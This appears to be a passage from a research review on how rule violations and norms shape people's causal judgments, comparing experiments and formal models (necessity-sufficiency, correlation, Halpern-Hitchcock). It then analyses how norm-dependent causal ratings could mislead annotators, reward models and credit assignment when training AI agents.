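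Sytsma could also say that people thought a rule-breaker should have foreseen the accident. Güver and Kneer tested this in their last two experiments. In the first, 960 people judged how foreseeable the fire was, some before they learned of it and some afterwards. Those who knew about the fire found it more foreseeable when Mark had broken a rule. But Güver and Kneer concluded that this was largely hindsight, and once they corrected for hindsight, foreseeability could not explain the effect.

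The counterfactual view has trouble here too, because Mark would still have been smoking if he had worn the cap. A defender could say that readers imagine a different alternative, such as the organizers turning Mark away at the gate for being half-naked, which would have kept his cigarette out of the crowd. This defense is less plausible for the knot, because nobody would have confiscated his trash.

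The finding that silly rules made a difference fits most easily with Samland and Waldmann's view that people are answering a question about accountability, because that view doesn't require their answers to be sensible. But the view would have fit just as easily if the rules had made no difference, so the result gives it little support.

Alicke's view has its own difficulty, because the relevant rules kept much of their effect when people could compare cases side by side. Güver and Kneer suggest that some biases persist even when people reflect on them. For example, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that describing a choice as "lives saved" or "lives lost" still swayed people after they had seen that their answers were inconsistent. This may be right, but if a bias can either vanish or persist on reflection, the side-by-side test can't count against Alicke's view.

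Güver and Kneer also found that once they took blame ratings into account, the rules had no significant remaining effect on causal ratings. This fits Alicke's account, but the same people gave both ratings, so the analysis can't show that blame came first. *Causation, Foreseeability, and Norms*, an earlier conference paper (Güver and Kneer, 2023), reports the same two festival experiments, so it is not an independent replication. The two papers give different correlations between causal and responsibility ratings in the side-by-side experiment (0.82 and 0.79 in the earlier one, 0.73 and 0.55 in the later one), which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

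Annotators usually see one log at a time, like the people in the separate groups. So they might judge an agent to be more of a cause of a crash because it ignored a formatting rule, even if formatting had nothing to do with the crash. Showing annotators the same log with and without the rule would probably remove most of this effect. It would help much less when the rule is relevant to the failure, which is presumably the more common problem.

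### Learning from many cases

In the experiments so far, people read or watched a single episode and then judged it. Danks and colleagues instead showed people many cases, one by one, and asked them to work out what effect something had.

In the first experiment, 63 students read about Jones, who hates his neighbor Smith for no good reason. Smith is growing the last orchids of a species that could provide a cure for cancer. Jones steals a bottle labeled "poison" and injects the liquid into one of Smith's hoses. But the farmer who owned the bottle reuses his bottles, so the liquid might be poison, fertilizer or plain water. The students then saw 48 plants, learned which ones the liquid had reached and which had flowered or died, and rated the liquid's effect from −100 (always kills the plant) to +100 (always makes it flower). They did the same for a neutral story about whether contact with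 a tropical plant causes a rash.

The students based their answers on the cases. When the outcome followed 75% of the time with the supposed cause and 25% of the time without it, the average rating was about 45. When the two frequencies were equal, it was about 8, and when they were reversed, it was about −26. Whether the story was about Jones or the rash made no significant difference ($p = 0.38$). A second experiment, with 48 students and a different villain, a chemotherapy executive who secretly prunes a rival's plants, gave the same result ($p = 0.92$). Students in the first experiment did blame Jones, giving him an average blame rating of 7.9 out of 9, but how much they blamed him didn't predict their causal ratings.

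Finding no difference in samples this small doesn't show that there was none. Danks and colleagues calculated that their experiments had an 80% and a 68% chance of detecting what they call a small effect ($f = 0.25$). By the usual convention, 0.25 is a medium effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. But an effect as large as those in the pen or computer stories would probably have shown up in at least one experiment.

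To check that the villain in their story seemed bad enough to affect causal ratings, Danks and colleagues also ran a verbal version with 191 people. Instead of seeing the plants, people read that, for instance, "most" of those the liquid reached had died, compared with "a few" of the others. This time the moral story did get higher causal ratings than the neutral one. In that example, the ratings were 6.15 and 4.31 on a scale from −10 to 10. Danks and colleagues concluded that moral considerations affect how people reason about descriptions but not how they learn from cases.

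The verbal experiment isn't strong enough for that conclusion. The bottle in the moral story was labeled "poison", so people had a good reason to expect the liquid to kill plants, whatever they thought of Jones. In another comparison, "about half" of the plants died with or without the liquid, but Danks and colleagues print a neutral text for it that repeats the wording of a different condition. The average ratings in those two neutral conditions are nearly identical (−1.77 and −1.90), as expected if participants had read the same text in both. The printed instructions for the moral story also have the rating scale backwards.

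A simpler reading is that expectations and attitudes matter most when the evidence is vague. The label on the bottle can influence judgments much more when the evidence is described with words like "most" and "a few" than when it comes from 48 plants. The students also answered a different kind of question from the ones in the pen and festival stories. They judged what the liquid does to plants in general, rather than who caused a particular orchid to die.

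### Asking annotators about structure

An obvious remedy is to stop asking annotators for "the cause". A developer who wants to know which actions the breakage depended on could ask, "If the coding agent had run the test, and everything before that point had stayed the same, would the program still have broken?" The developer could ask the same about the planning agent's vague instruction, and ask separately which agent failed to do what it should have.

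Three of the explanations suggest this would work fairly well. If Sytsma is right, the new question avoids a word that means "responsible". If Samland and Waldmann are right, it removes the ambiguity, and the separate question about fault gives annotators another place to express their disapproval. If the counterfactual view is right, annotators neglect some alternatives because nothing brings them to mind, and the new question does so. This only works if the developer asks about every plausible step, because asking only about the suspicious one would reintroduce the norm through the choice of question.

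On Alicke's view, someone who wants to blame the coding agent may convince themselves that the test would have prevented the damage, since people usually have to guess whether it would have. Better wording can't fix this when the log lacks the evidence to settle the question.

Danks and colleagues' learning experiments suggest giving annotators that evidence. Developers can often rerun software, which is impossible in the Professor Smith case. They could change one step, run the agent twenty times from there, and show annotators how often the task succeeded. The annotators would then be counting more than judging, and a developer may not need them. Where rerunning is too expensive, asking about each step still looks better than asking a single question about "the cause", though this is a prediction and not a finding.

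### What a model learns when it copies the effect

Suppose a model trained on ordinary causal labels identifies the professor as the cause. If Alicke is right, the model has learned an error, because the labelers thought they were describing what happened, but their wish to blame someone distorted the description. When the rule is silly, most of them would apparently retract that judgment if they saw the two versions together.

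If Sytsma is right, the model has learned to use the word "cause" correctly, and any mistake is the developer's, for assuming that the word refers only to whether one event depended on another. Correcting the model would make it worse at talking to people, just as it would be worse if it left out tomatoes, because they are fruit, whenever someone asked for vegetables.

On Samland and Waldmann's view, the labels record whom people hold accountable, and the model has learned this accurately. The labels would be fine training data for a model meant to predict accountability, but the developer has mistaken them for judgments of cause.

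The counterfactual view is the most favorable to the reward model. On this view, the model has learned which alternatives people consider worth thinking about. This knowledge is useful, but Engelmann and Kirfel's results on intervention suggest that it is less useful than Hitchcock and Knobe hoped. The model would also be wrong to infer from it that the assistant's pen made no difference.

More than one of these explanations is probably true. The effect of the green cap is hard to explain without some bias, and blame does not easily explain the results for malfunctioning tools and unlikely dice rolls. All four explanations still fit the effect of relevant rules that people knowingly break, which is the case that matters most for labels. A single model could therefore have learned an error from some of its labels and ordinary English from others. Testing it on a story with a silly rule would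 help to separate the two. If the missing cap makes the model more likely to name Mark, it has copied a judgment that most people abandoned when they could compare.

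## Formal models of the norm effect

Researchers have turned the counterfactual explanation into models that predict how strongly people will rate each cause. The models' inputs are the causal structure, written as an equation, and the *normality* of each factor, which depends on both how common it is and whether it ought to happen. Their most surprising prediction is that breaking a rule sometimes makes a person seem *less* of a cause.

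### Ranking possible worlds

One test of causation asks whether the outcome would still have happened without a given factor. It works poorly when either of two factors would have been enough. If lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, the forest would have burned without the lightning and also without the match, so the test counts neither as a cause. In 2005, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with this by letting the test change other facts as well. If we suppose that the arsonist never dropped the match, the fire depends on the lightning. Much of their definition restricts which changes are allowed, because otherwise a backup assassin who never acted could count as the cause of a death.

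Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) added normality to this definition in *Graded Causation and Defaults*. They describe a *world* by listing the value of every variable, and rank worlds by how normal they are. A *witness* is an imagined world with neither the factor nor the outcome, which shows that the outcome depended on the factor. A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what really happened. The best cause is the one with the most normal witness.

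In the pen case, the witness for the professor's act is a world where he leaves the pens alone and the assistant takes one, so everyone follows the rule. The witness for the assistant's act is a world where the professor still breaks the rule and the assistant doesn't take a pen, though she is allowed to. The first world is more normal, so the professor's act is the better cause. If assistants nearly always take pens, the second world is less normal than the actual world, and the assistant's act doesn't count as a cause.

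Normality also separates cases that have the same equations. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, but a bodyguard has already put an antidote in it. Either the assassin's restraint or the antidote was enough for the victim to survive, so the case has the same structure as the forest fire. Yet most people think the match helped cause the fire but the antidote did not save the victim. To show that survival depended on the antidote, we would have to imagine the assassin using the poison. Halpern and Hitchcock can exclude that world because people don't typically poison coffee.

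The ranking doesn't change the equations or which counterfactuals are true. Even if the model doesn't count the assistant's act as a cause, it is still true that a pen would have been left if she hadn't taken one. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that their notion of a cause depends on values and context, and think that people who want something objective should look to the causal structure instead.

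The model's weakness is that it can fit almost any verdict. Suppose a neighbor doesn't water a homeowner's flowers during a dry spell, and the flowers die. Some philosophers call the neighbor's failure a cause. Others think failures to act are never causes, and still others think they are causes only when the person was supposed to act. Halpern and Hitchcock can reproduce each view by changing the ranking. This is useful for describing a disagreement, but the model predicts little until someone has fixed the ranking on other grounds.

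It also can't separate the two acts in a disjunctive version of the pen case. Suppose there were two pens and the receptionist needed both, so that losing either would have been a problem. Then the only world without a problem is the one where neither person takes a pen. That world is the witness for both acts, so they rank equally.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Icard and colleagues proposed that people answer a causal question by imagining the situation several times. Each time, someone wondering about the professor's act imagines him either taking a pen or not, and the more normal the act is, the more often they imagine it. If they imagine him not taking one, they leave everything else as it was and check whether the problem goes away, which tests for *necessity*. If they imagine him taking one, they imagine the other facts afresh and check whether the problem still occurs, which tests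 for *sufficiency*. The model's rating of a cause is the share of checks that succeed.

With many imagined cases, this share approaches

$$\kappa = (1-p)\,N + p\,S$$

where $p$ is the chance of imagining the factor present, $N$ is the chance that a necessity check succeeds, and $S$ is the chance that a sufficiency check succeeds.

When the outcome needs both factors, removing either one always prevents it, so $N = 1$. The factor is sufficient only if the other factor is also present, so $S$ equals the normality of the other factor. Suppose the professor's act has a normality of 0.2, because it breaks the rule, and the assistant's has a normality of 0.8. (These numbers are only for illustration.) Then

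$$\kappa_{\text{professor}} = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$$

$$\kappa_{\text{assistant}} = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$$

Out of 100 imagined cases, the professor leaves the pens alone in 80, and the check succeeds in all of them. He takes a pen in the other 20, and the check succeeds in the 16 where the assistant takes one too, because a problem then occurs. That makes 96 successes for the professor. The same count for the assistant gives 20 plus 16, or 36.

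Older measures of causal strength don't behave this way. One of them, $\Delta P$, is the amount by which a factor raises the probability of the outcome. It gives the professor 0.8 and the assistant 0.2, which correctly ranks the professor higher. But the professor's score depends only on how normal it is for the assistant to take a pen, so it would stay the same if the department started letting professors take pens, whereas the experiments show that people's ratings of the professor would fall.

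In the disjunctive version, losing either pen is a problem. Neither act was necessary, because the other would have caused the problem anyway, so $N = 0$. Each was sufficient, so $S = 1$. The formula reduces to $\kappa = p$, which gives the professor 0.2 and the assistant 0.8. The rule-breaker is now rated as much *less* of a cause. Icard and colleagues call this *abnormal deflation*, and they call the usual norm effect *abnormal inflation*.

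### Correlation across imagined cases

Quillien (2020) proposed a different calculation, which Quillien and Lucas developed further in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (2023). On this view, people also imagine many versions of what happened, but they judge how closely the factor and the outcome go together across all the versions, rather than checking separately for necessity and sufficiency. When the factors are independent of one another, as in the pen case, this measure is the correlation between factor and outcome.

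Using the same normality numbers, the professor takes a pen in 20 of 100 imagined cases, and there is a problem in 16 of those. There is never a problem when he doesn't take one. His act therefore raises the chance of a problem from 0 to 80%. The assistant takes a pen in 80 cases, but there is a problem in only 16 of them, so her act raises the chance from 0 to 20%. To turn each difference into a correlation, we multiply it by the standard deviation of the act and divide by the standard deviation of the outcome:

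$$r_{\text{professor}} = 0.8 \times \frac{0.40}{0.367} \approx 0.87 \qquad r_{\text{assistant}} = 0.2 \times \frac{0.40}{0.367} \approx 0.22$$

In the disjunctive version, the two results trade places.

These figures assume that people imagine each act exactly as often as its normality suggests, whatever actually happened. Quillien and Lucas think this is wrong. If Alice wins a game by drawing two rare colored balls, the natural alternative isn't a game where she draws two black ones, even though that is the likeliest result. They therefore suppose that people keep each fact as it really was with probability $s$, and imagine it afresh the rest of the time. Since both people did take pens, the chance of imagining each act becomes

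$$s + (1-s)\,p$$

The value of $s$ that best fitted their experiments was 0.73. This raises the chance from 0.2 to about 0.78 for the professor and from 0.8 to about 0.95 for the assistant. The order of the ratings stays the same, but the gaps shrink:

| Model | Professor, both acts needed | Assistant, both acts needed | Professor, either act enough | Assistant, either act enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
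| Necessity and sufficiency | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Correlation, normality alone | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Correlation, $s = 0.73$ | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Quillien and Lucas estimated $s$ from games of chance, so the last row is a guess about how the model would apply to a broken rule. Neither they nor Icard and colleagues claim to have shown that people imagine dozens of cases before answering. The formulas could describe people's ratings well even if people arrive at those ratings in some other way.

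### Does the effect reverse?

To test for abnormal deflation, Icard and colleagues used the motion detector story about Billy and Suzy and wrote three new ones. Earlier experiments had asked about Suzy, who follows the rules, but the 426 participants left after exclusions in this one rated how much Billy caused the outcome. When the outcome needed both people, Billy's mean rating was 5.61 if he broke a rule and 3.37 if he didn't. When either person was enough, his mean rating was 3.25 if he broke a rule and 4.18 if he didn't.

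A second experiment, with 370 people, used unlikely events instead of broken rules and showed the same pattern. When the outcome required both events, people rated an event 5.58 as a cause if it was unlikely and 4.58 if it was likely. When either event was enough, the ratings were 3.89 for an unlikely event and 4.67 for a likely one.

Alicke's view and the other explanations that rely on blame or responsibility have trouble explaining this. Billy does the same wrong thing in both structures, and it is hard to see why wanting to blame him would lower his causal rating in one of them. Icard and colleagues say that blame could still affect judgments elsewhere, and one of their results suggests that it does. In the story with a good outcome (a car starts), breaking a rule raised Billy's rating less than in the other stories. Their formula has no term for whether the outcome is good, and they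 suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good.

However, Kirfel and Phillips mostly failed to replicate the reversal for broken rules. The reversal has more support for probabilities. Most adults in Ozdemir and Walker's experiments chose the normal factor when either factor alone was enough. Quillien and Lucas describe the same tendency in a 2019 study by Morris and colleagues, who asked people about games where a player draws balls from urns.

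Morris and colleagues also found that when either draw was enough to win, people gave a draw a higher rating if the other draw was unlikely. The correlation model predicts this, but the necessity and sufficiency model does not, because $\kappa = p$ does not depend on the other draw's probability. Kominsky and colleagues, however, found no such influence when either cause was enough, whether they used the motion detector or the dice. Each model therefore fits one set of results, and it isn't clear which feature of the experiments explains the difference.

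### When both people break a rule

The necessity and sufficiency model also predicts a statistical interaction, which its inventors noticed only later. Breaking a rule should raise a person's causal rating more when the other person breaks one too. Suppose again that an act has a normality of 0.8 if the rules permit it and 0.2 if they forbid it. Forbidding the professor to take a pen then raises his rating from 0.84 to 0.96 if the assistant may take pens, and from 0.36 to 0.84 if the assistant may not.

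Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, tested this with 1,000 people and five stories about Sam and Brook, including the pen story. In a new story, Sam and Brook take a library's only copies of a new book. Each either checks a copy out or, because of unpaid late fees, slips it into a bag. Participants rated how much Sam caused the library to run out of copies. Across the five stories, breaking a moral norm raised Sam's rating by 2.30 points on the seven-point scale when Brook behaved well and by 2.75 when Brook behaved badly.

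A second experiment, with 3,000 people, used norms of proper functioning. One story was a version of the two wires touching a battery, and the other was about an alien's organs. A malfunction raised a part's rating by 0.98 points when the other part worked properly and by 1.55 when it didn't. The interaction was statistically significant in both experiments ($p = 0.019$ and $p < 0.001$).

The results from Gill and colleagues call for some caution. They had to exclude 2,060 people from the second experiment, about two in five of the participants, and some of the averages they print run in the opposite direction to the effects they describe. This looks like a labeling mistake, so the differences given here come from their more detailed comparisons.

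The interaction is also smaller than the model would lead us to expect. If permitted acts are equally normal for Sam and Brook, and forbidden acts are too, the rating gap between someone who alone breaks a rule and someone who alone keeps it should equal the difference in normality between a permitted and a forbidden act (both are 0.6 in the pen case). The interaction should equal the square of this gap. In the first experiment, the gap was 3.18 points on a scale spanning six points, or 0.53 of the scale. Its square is 0.28, or about 1.7 points, but the observed interaction was 0.45 points. For wires and organs, the same calculation gives about 1.0 point, compared with an observed 0.57 points. People may not use the rating scale evenly, which could account for some of the difference. Still, the model seems to predict the direction of the interaction correctly but overestimate its size.

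Gill and colleagues also tested the original version of Quillien's correlation model, which ignores what actually happened. They tried 1,944 combinations of normality values, and the model predicted the interaction in only 47% of them. With the values 0.2 and 0.8, breaking a rule raises the predicted rating by 0.21 when the other person keeps the rules and by 0.19 when the other person breaks one, so there is almost no interaction. In the later version, with $s$ set to 0.73, the increases become 0.19 and 0.26. The 47% figure is therefore better evidence against the original version than against the later one.

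Gill and colleagues looked for the interaction in data from Morris and colleagues' urn games, which involve statistical norms, and didn't find it. The interaction may occur only with prescriptive norms, or people may treat urns as a math puzzle and stop judging causes as they normally would.

### Comparing the models on games of chance

Quillien and Lucas first compared the models on nine existing datasets, but both models fitted these fairly well. They then designed four new studies in which the models' predictions differed.

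In the first experiment, 37 people considered a player who drew from four urns and needed at least three colored balls to win. Two urns had one colored ball in ten, and the other two had nine in ten. The player drew a colored ball from all four, so no single draw was necessary. The necessity and sufficiency model predicts that people will favor the likely draws as causes. The correlation model predicts the opposite, because winning correlates more strongly with success on the unlikely draws across the imagined games. People rated the unlikely draws higher, as the correlation model predicts, at 6.45 compared with 5.35 on a nine-point scale.

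The second study used three urns, where the chances of drawing a colored ball were 5%, 50% and 95%. The player needed at least two colored balls to win. When the player drew all three, people gave the 50% draw the highest causal rating. This fits the correlation model, because the 5% draw usually fails and the 95% draw usually succeeds, so the 50% draw tends to decide the game. When the player failed to draw a colored ball from the 95% urn but won anyway, people rated the 5% draw highest. Only the results of the draws differed between the two cases, so this change in ratings is the main evidence that people imagine cases close to the real one.

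The fourth study used a pinball-like game in which a top flipper sent a ball toward one of two lower flippers. The 357 participants rated how much the top flipper's direction caused a win. Their average rating was 7.11 when the lower flipper the ball never reached pointed away from a winning bucket, and 4.95 when it pointed toward one. This is reasonable, because in the second case the ball would have gone in whichever way the top flipper sent it. But the unused flipper's usual direction also had a small effect (6.10 compared with 5.91), which the necessity and sufficiency model did not predict.

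The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings in the last three studies.

| Study | Average ratings compared | Correlation model, $s = 0.73$ | Correlation model, probability alone | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (three urns) | 5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Third (balls of two colors) | 5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Fourth (flippers) | 8 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

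The version based on probability alone did badly each time, so the figures of 0.87 and 0.22 for the pen case are best treated as an illustration of the method. The other two models performed more similarly. The necessity and sufficiency model had the higher correlation in the third study, but five averages are very few for estimating a correlation, and the two models were almost tied on a measure that used individual answers. Quillien and Lucas also acknowledge that they tested only one definition of necessity and sufficiency, which Icard and colleagues had offered as a suggestion.

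A good fit also doesn't show that the correlation model is correct. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) asked people about a realistic situation with both immediate and more distant causes, and found that a new model, the Exogenous Sampler, did as well as the leading models. More importantly for the norm effect, the four new studies by Quillien and Lucas varied only the game and its odds, and none of them involved anyone breaking a rule.

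### One number for two kinds of norm

Researchers apply these models to broken rules by treating a forbidden act as though it were a rare one. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe gave this some support in 2017 by arguing that the ordinary idea of what is normal is part descriptive and part prescriptive. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that people substitute each kind of norm for the other. People are bad at keeping track of how often others do something, so they may rely on how others ought to behave. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that this can go wrong. For example, schools used to make left-handed children write with their right hands, as if being in the minority were a fault.

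Nobody has worked out how to combine an act's frequency and its acceptability into one number. Icard and colleagues assume only that the number rises with each, which isn't enough when the two conflict. They describe Roxborough and Cumby's version of the pen story, in which assistants are allowed to take pens but never do, while professors aren't allowed to but always do. People still tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't. The models can reproduce this if acceptability counts for more than frequency, but nothing in them implies that it should.

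Engelmann and Kirfel found that only prescriptive norms mattered in causal chains, which is harder to explain. If both kinds of norm change the same number, both should have had some effect.

The merged number is also a poor forecast. In the original story, professors usually do take pens, so a sensible estimate of the chance that Professor Smith takes one might be 0.8, the same as for the assistant. With that estimate, the necessity and sufficiency model gives both of them 0.84 and the norm effect disappears. The model needs something like 0.2 to match what people say. But someone who used 0.2 to predict how often the pens would run out would expect it on 16% of such mornings, when the better estimate is 64%. This matters if developers use causal ratings as training labels for a model that has to make predictions.

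Normality also varies between raters. Icard and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong on abortion and euthanasia, in which people with opposite moral views gave opposite causal judgments about those who carried them out. So even if raters agree about what depended on what, a single normality value may not fit them all, and a model that fits the average rating could be wrong about most of them.

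Some results, such as those for silly rules like the one about the green cap, don't fit no matter what number we choose. These formulas have also rarely been tested on causal chains, which Quillien and Lucas list among the cases that still need testing. Nearly all the tests used independent factors that led directly to the outcome. When factors depend on one another, the correlation model may no longer reduce to a simple correlation.

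## What a learner does with norm-dependent labels

The necessity and sufficiency model gave the professor a causal rating of 0.96 and the assistant 0.36, although the shortage depended equally on both. Training a model on ratings like these can go wrong, depending on how the developer interprets them.

### Ratings treated as effects

One mistake is to treat a rating as the effect of an *intervention*, which changes one factor from outside and leaves the others alone. A world model trained this way would learn that stopping the professor lowers the chance of a shortage by 96 percentage points and stopping the assistant lowers it by only 36. If both are about to take a pen, it would predict a 4% chance of a shortage if the professor is stopped and 64% if the assistant is. The right answer is 0% in both cases, because one pen would be left.

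This could easily lead to a bad plan. Suppose a shortage reduces reward by 10, stopping the professor reduces it by 4 because he argues, and stopping the assistant reduces it by 1. The true net benefit is 6 for stopping the professor and 9 for stopping the assistant, but the model predicts 5.6 and 2.6, so a planner that relies on it will stop the professor.

Unequal ratings are sometimes a reasonable guide to intervention. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022) point out in *Inference From Explanation* that when an outcome needs both a rare factor and a common one, the rare one makes more difference on average. Someone who names the rare factor is therefore naming the more useful one to change.

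The pen case is different because professors usually take pens too. If professors and assistants both take pens on 80% of mornings, each person's choice changes the chance of a shortage by 80 percentage points. The professor is rated higher because of the rule, but knowing the rule doesn't help us predict the effect of stopping him any better.

### Ratings used as penalties

Now suppose the developer uses the ratings to train a *policy*, which is a model that chooses actions. A pen is worth 5 to whoever takes it, and a shortage costs 10. After a shortage, the developer charges each person 10 times their causal rating. If the other person is sure to take a pen, the learned scores for taking one are

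$$\text{professor: } 5 - 10 \times 0.96 = -4.6 \qquad \text{assistant: } 5 - 10 \times 0.36 = +1.4$$

Leaving the pen scores 0. The true value of taking it is $5 - 10 = -5$ for either person, since a pen would have been left otherwise. A policy trained on these scores will leave the pen when it acts as the professor but take it when it acts as the assistant, who is permitted to, causing a net loss of 5.

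The penalty for the professor, who broke the rule, is almost exactly right. The error comes from penalizing the assistant, who kept the rule, too lightly. The assistant's policy goes wrong whenever a pen is worth between 3.6 and 10, while the professor's goes wrong only between 9.6 and 10.

These ratings came from a formula and made-up normality values, but people's actual ratings lead to the same choices. Clarke and colleagues give average ratings of 5.2 and 2.8 for the pen case, which become 0.70 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores are then −2 for the professor and +2 for the assistant.

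The assistant's score is positive only because someone else broke a rule. If the department allowed everyone to take pens, the formula would give both people 0.84, and both would score −3.4. Forbidding the professor to take one raises the assistant's score from −3.4 to +1.4, although the assistant's act and its effects are the same. The training signal then contains the superseding effect that Kominsky and colleagues found. Similarly, a planning agent might learn to keep writing vague instructions as long as the coding agent keeps skipping required tests.

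One could defend the ratings as a way of coordinating, but only if the professor responds to the penalty. If both people were agents trained on these scores, the professor would leave the pen, the assistant would take one, and there would be no shortage. That is the best possible result, and rules about who may use something often exist to achieve it. But if the professor is a human who ignores emails, the assistant trained on these ratings would still take the last pen, however likely he was to take one, because its expected penalty never exceeds 3.6.

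*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) argues instead that the credit for each action should reflect its causal effect on the total reward. Its method redistributes reward among actions without changing the best policy. Human causal ratings don't guarantee this, and here they change the assistant's best choice from leaving the pen to taking it.

### Changing the rule or the structure

Suppose the department reverses the rule after training, so that professors may take pens and assistants may not. The true values stay the same, but the reward model's scores depend on what it learned from data in which the rule never varied.

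The reward model may have learned to penalize professors heavily. If so, its scores stay the same when the rule is reversed, and the assistant's policy keeps taking pens, which is now forbidden as well as harmful. Or the model may have learned to penalize breaking the rule heavily. In that case, if its input includes the new rule, the two scores swap, and the professor's policy now causes the shortage. The developer can't tell from the original training data which of these the model learned, but can find out by testing it with the rule reversed.

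The scores also change in the disjunctive version, where losing either pen causes a problem and the ratings are 0.2 for the professor and 0.8 for the assistant. If the other person is sure to take a pen, the problem will happen anyway, so taking one gains 5 and does no further harm. But the learned score for taking a pen is +3 for the professor and −3 for the assistant, so the assistant gives up a pen for no benefit.

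| Case (the other person takes a pen) | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Both acts needed, true value | −5 | −5 |
| Both acts needed, professor breaks the rule | −4.6 | +1.4 |
| Both acts needed, everyone may take pens | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Both acts needed, rule reversed, new ratings | +1.4 | −4.6 |
| Either act enough, true value | +5 | +5 |
| Either act enough, professor breaks the rule | +3 | −3 |

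The last row is the least certain because Kirfel and Phillips mostly failed to replicate the lower ratings for rule-breakers in disjunctive cases. If people blame the professor in these cases too, he becomes the one who gives up a pen without any benefit.

### One set of labels, two structures

The developer might hope to work backward from the ratings to the causal structure. Let $p_P$ and $p_A$ be the normality of the professor's and the assistant's acts. The formula from Icard and colleagues then gives the professor

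$$\kappa_P = 1 - p_P + p_P\,p_A \ \text{ if both acts are needed,} \qquad \kappa_P = p_P \ \text{ if either is enough}$$

and the assistant's rating has the same form. Ratings of 0.96 and 0.36 fit a case where both acts were needed and the normality values were 0.2 and 0.8. They fit equally well if either act was enough and the values were 0.96 and 0.36. In the first case, the professor did something abnormal, and stopping either person would have prevented the shortage. In the second, the assistant did something abnormal, and stopping only one of them would have prevented nothing.

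Hiring more annotators wouldn't help, because the developer would only measure the same two ratings, 0.96 and 0.36, more precisely. Statisticians call a quantity *unidentified* when even unlimited data of the same kind can't determine it. Here the causal structure and the norms are both unidentified unless the developer knows something about the other.

Some ratings do settle the question within this formula. For instance, no normality values in the conjunctive version give ratings of 0.2 and 0.8. But real ratings are noisy and people use scales differently, so relying on this would be unwise. A label that only names the professor contains even less information.

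A record of a single failure poses a similar problem, even without labels. If an agent makes two mistakes and its task fails, the failure may have required both mistakes or only one, and the log could look the same either way. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, acknowledge that one run isn't enough to identify what each decision contributed. Their training method therefore divides the penalty equally among the decisions it counts as responsible, which they describe as a neutral convention. In the pen case, an equal split would give each person a penalty of 5, so taking a pen would score 0 for both. That treats them alike, but it still understates the harm that either could have prevented.

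### What listeners infer from an explanation

People face the same identification problem when they hear an explanation. Kirfel and colleagues give the example of a flatmate, Suzy, who has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knows one subject well and the other badly, but you have forgotten which. If she says "I got into med school because I passed anatomy", you will probably guess that anatomy was her weak subject, because you know that the structure is conjunctive and that people tend to cite the unexpected event.

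To test this, the experimenters showed people animations of either balls passing through barriers or the office motion detector story, in which Billy or Suzy should have stayed away. In the balls version, one barrier let a ball through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Participants first chose an explanation themselves. They then learned that someone called Ben had explained a similar scene by naming one ball or one employee, and they had to work out what Ben had seen.

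In the first experiment, 154 people knew the structure and inferred whether Ben had named the normal or the abnormal factor. On a scale where 100 meant definitely abnormal, their average answer was 85 when the outcome needed both factors and 41 when either was enough. Asked to choose an explanation themselves, 89% picked the abnormal factor when both were needed and 32% did when either was enough.

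In the second experiment, 143 people knew which factor was abnormal and had to infer the structure. They leaned toward a conjunctive structure when Ben named the abnormal factor, averaging 74 out of 100, compared with 27 when he named the normal one. Statistical and prescriptive norms gave similar results in both inference tasks.

Kirfel and colleagues compare these answers with *Bayes' rule*, which gives the probability of each structure after hearing the explanation. In the second experiment, 87% of people chose the abnormal factor when both were needed, and 33% did when either was enough. If the two structures are equally likely beforehand, then

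$$P(\text{conjunctive} \mid \text{Ben names the abnormal factor}) = \frac{0.87}{0.87 + 0.33} \approx 0.73$$

which is close to the observed 74. For an explanation that names the normal factor, the paper gives a probability of 0.275 and says the prediction is symmetric. This looks like a mistake, because the same rule gives $0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67) \approx 0.16$. People were therefore more cautious than Bayes' rule recommends in that case, although they leaned the right way.

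These experiments also bear on the disputed reversal for broken rules. In the first experiment's disjunctive office scene, 63% of participants chose the employee who was supposed to be there. This is in the direction Icard and colleagues predicted, but with only 41 participants it could be chance. The second experiment supports the prediction more, because the structure changed people's choices more in the office scenes than in the balls scenes.

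A learner could copy what these listeners did, but the listeners already knew either the structure or the norm, had only two possible scenes to choose between, and could assume that Ben had seen everything. Kirfel and colleagues point out that a listener who knew neither the structure nor the norm could conclude only that the cited factor was abnormal in a conjunctive case or normal in a disjunctive one. They suggest that this may sometimes be enough, because the cited factor is the better place to intervene in both cases. That doesn't follow when the norm is a rule that people routinely break, as the pen case shows.

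### Learning from a wrong model of the human

Researchers have studied a more general version of this problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. Any such method needs a model of how people's goals lead to their behavior. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models a person giving feedback as choosing from a set of options, where the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward. Researchers call such a person *Boltzmann-rational*. The model covers comparisons, corrections and even switching off a robot.

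Jeon and colleagues also describe a hypothetical "credit assignment" type of feedback, where a person picks the part of a robot's behavior with the highest reward. Failure attribution can be modeled as the reverse, with the annotator picking the worst step. This model predicts an even split in the conjunctive office scenes, because Billy and Suzy contribute equally. But 87% of people in the first experiment by Kirfel and colleagues named the rule-breaker. A learner using the model would infer that the rule-breaker's act was worse by $\ln(0.87/0.13) \approx 1.9$ units of reward. Jeon and colleagues warn that adapting to feedback with a wrong model of the human might do more harm than good.

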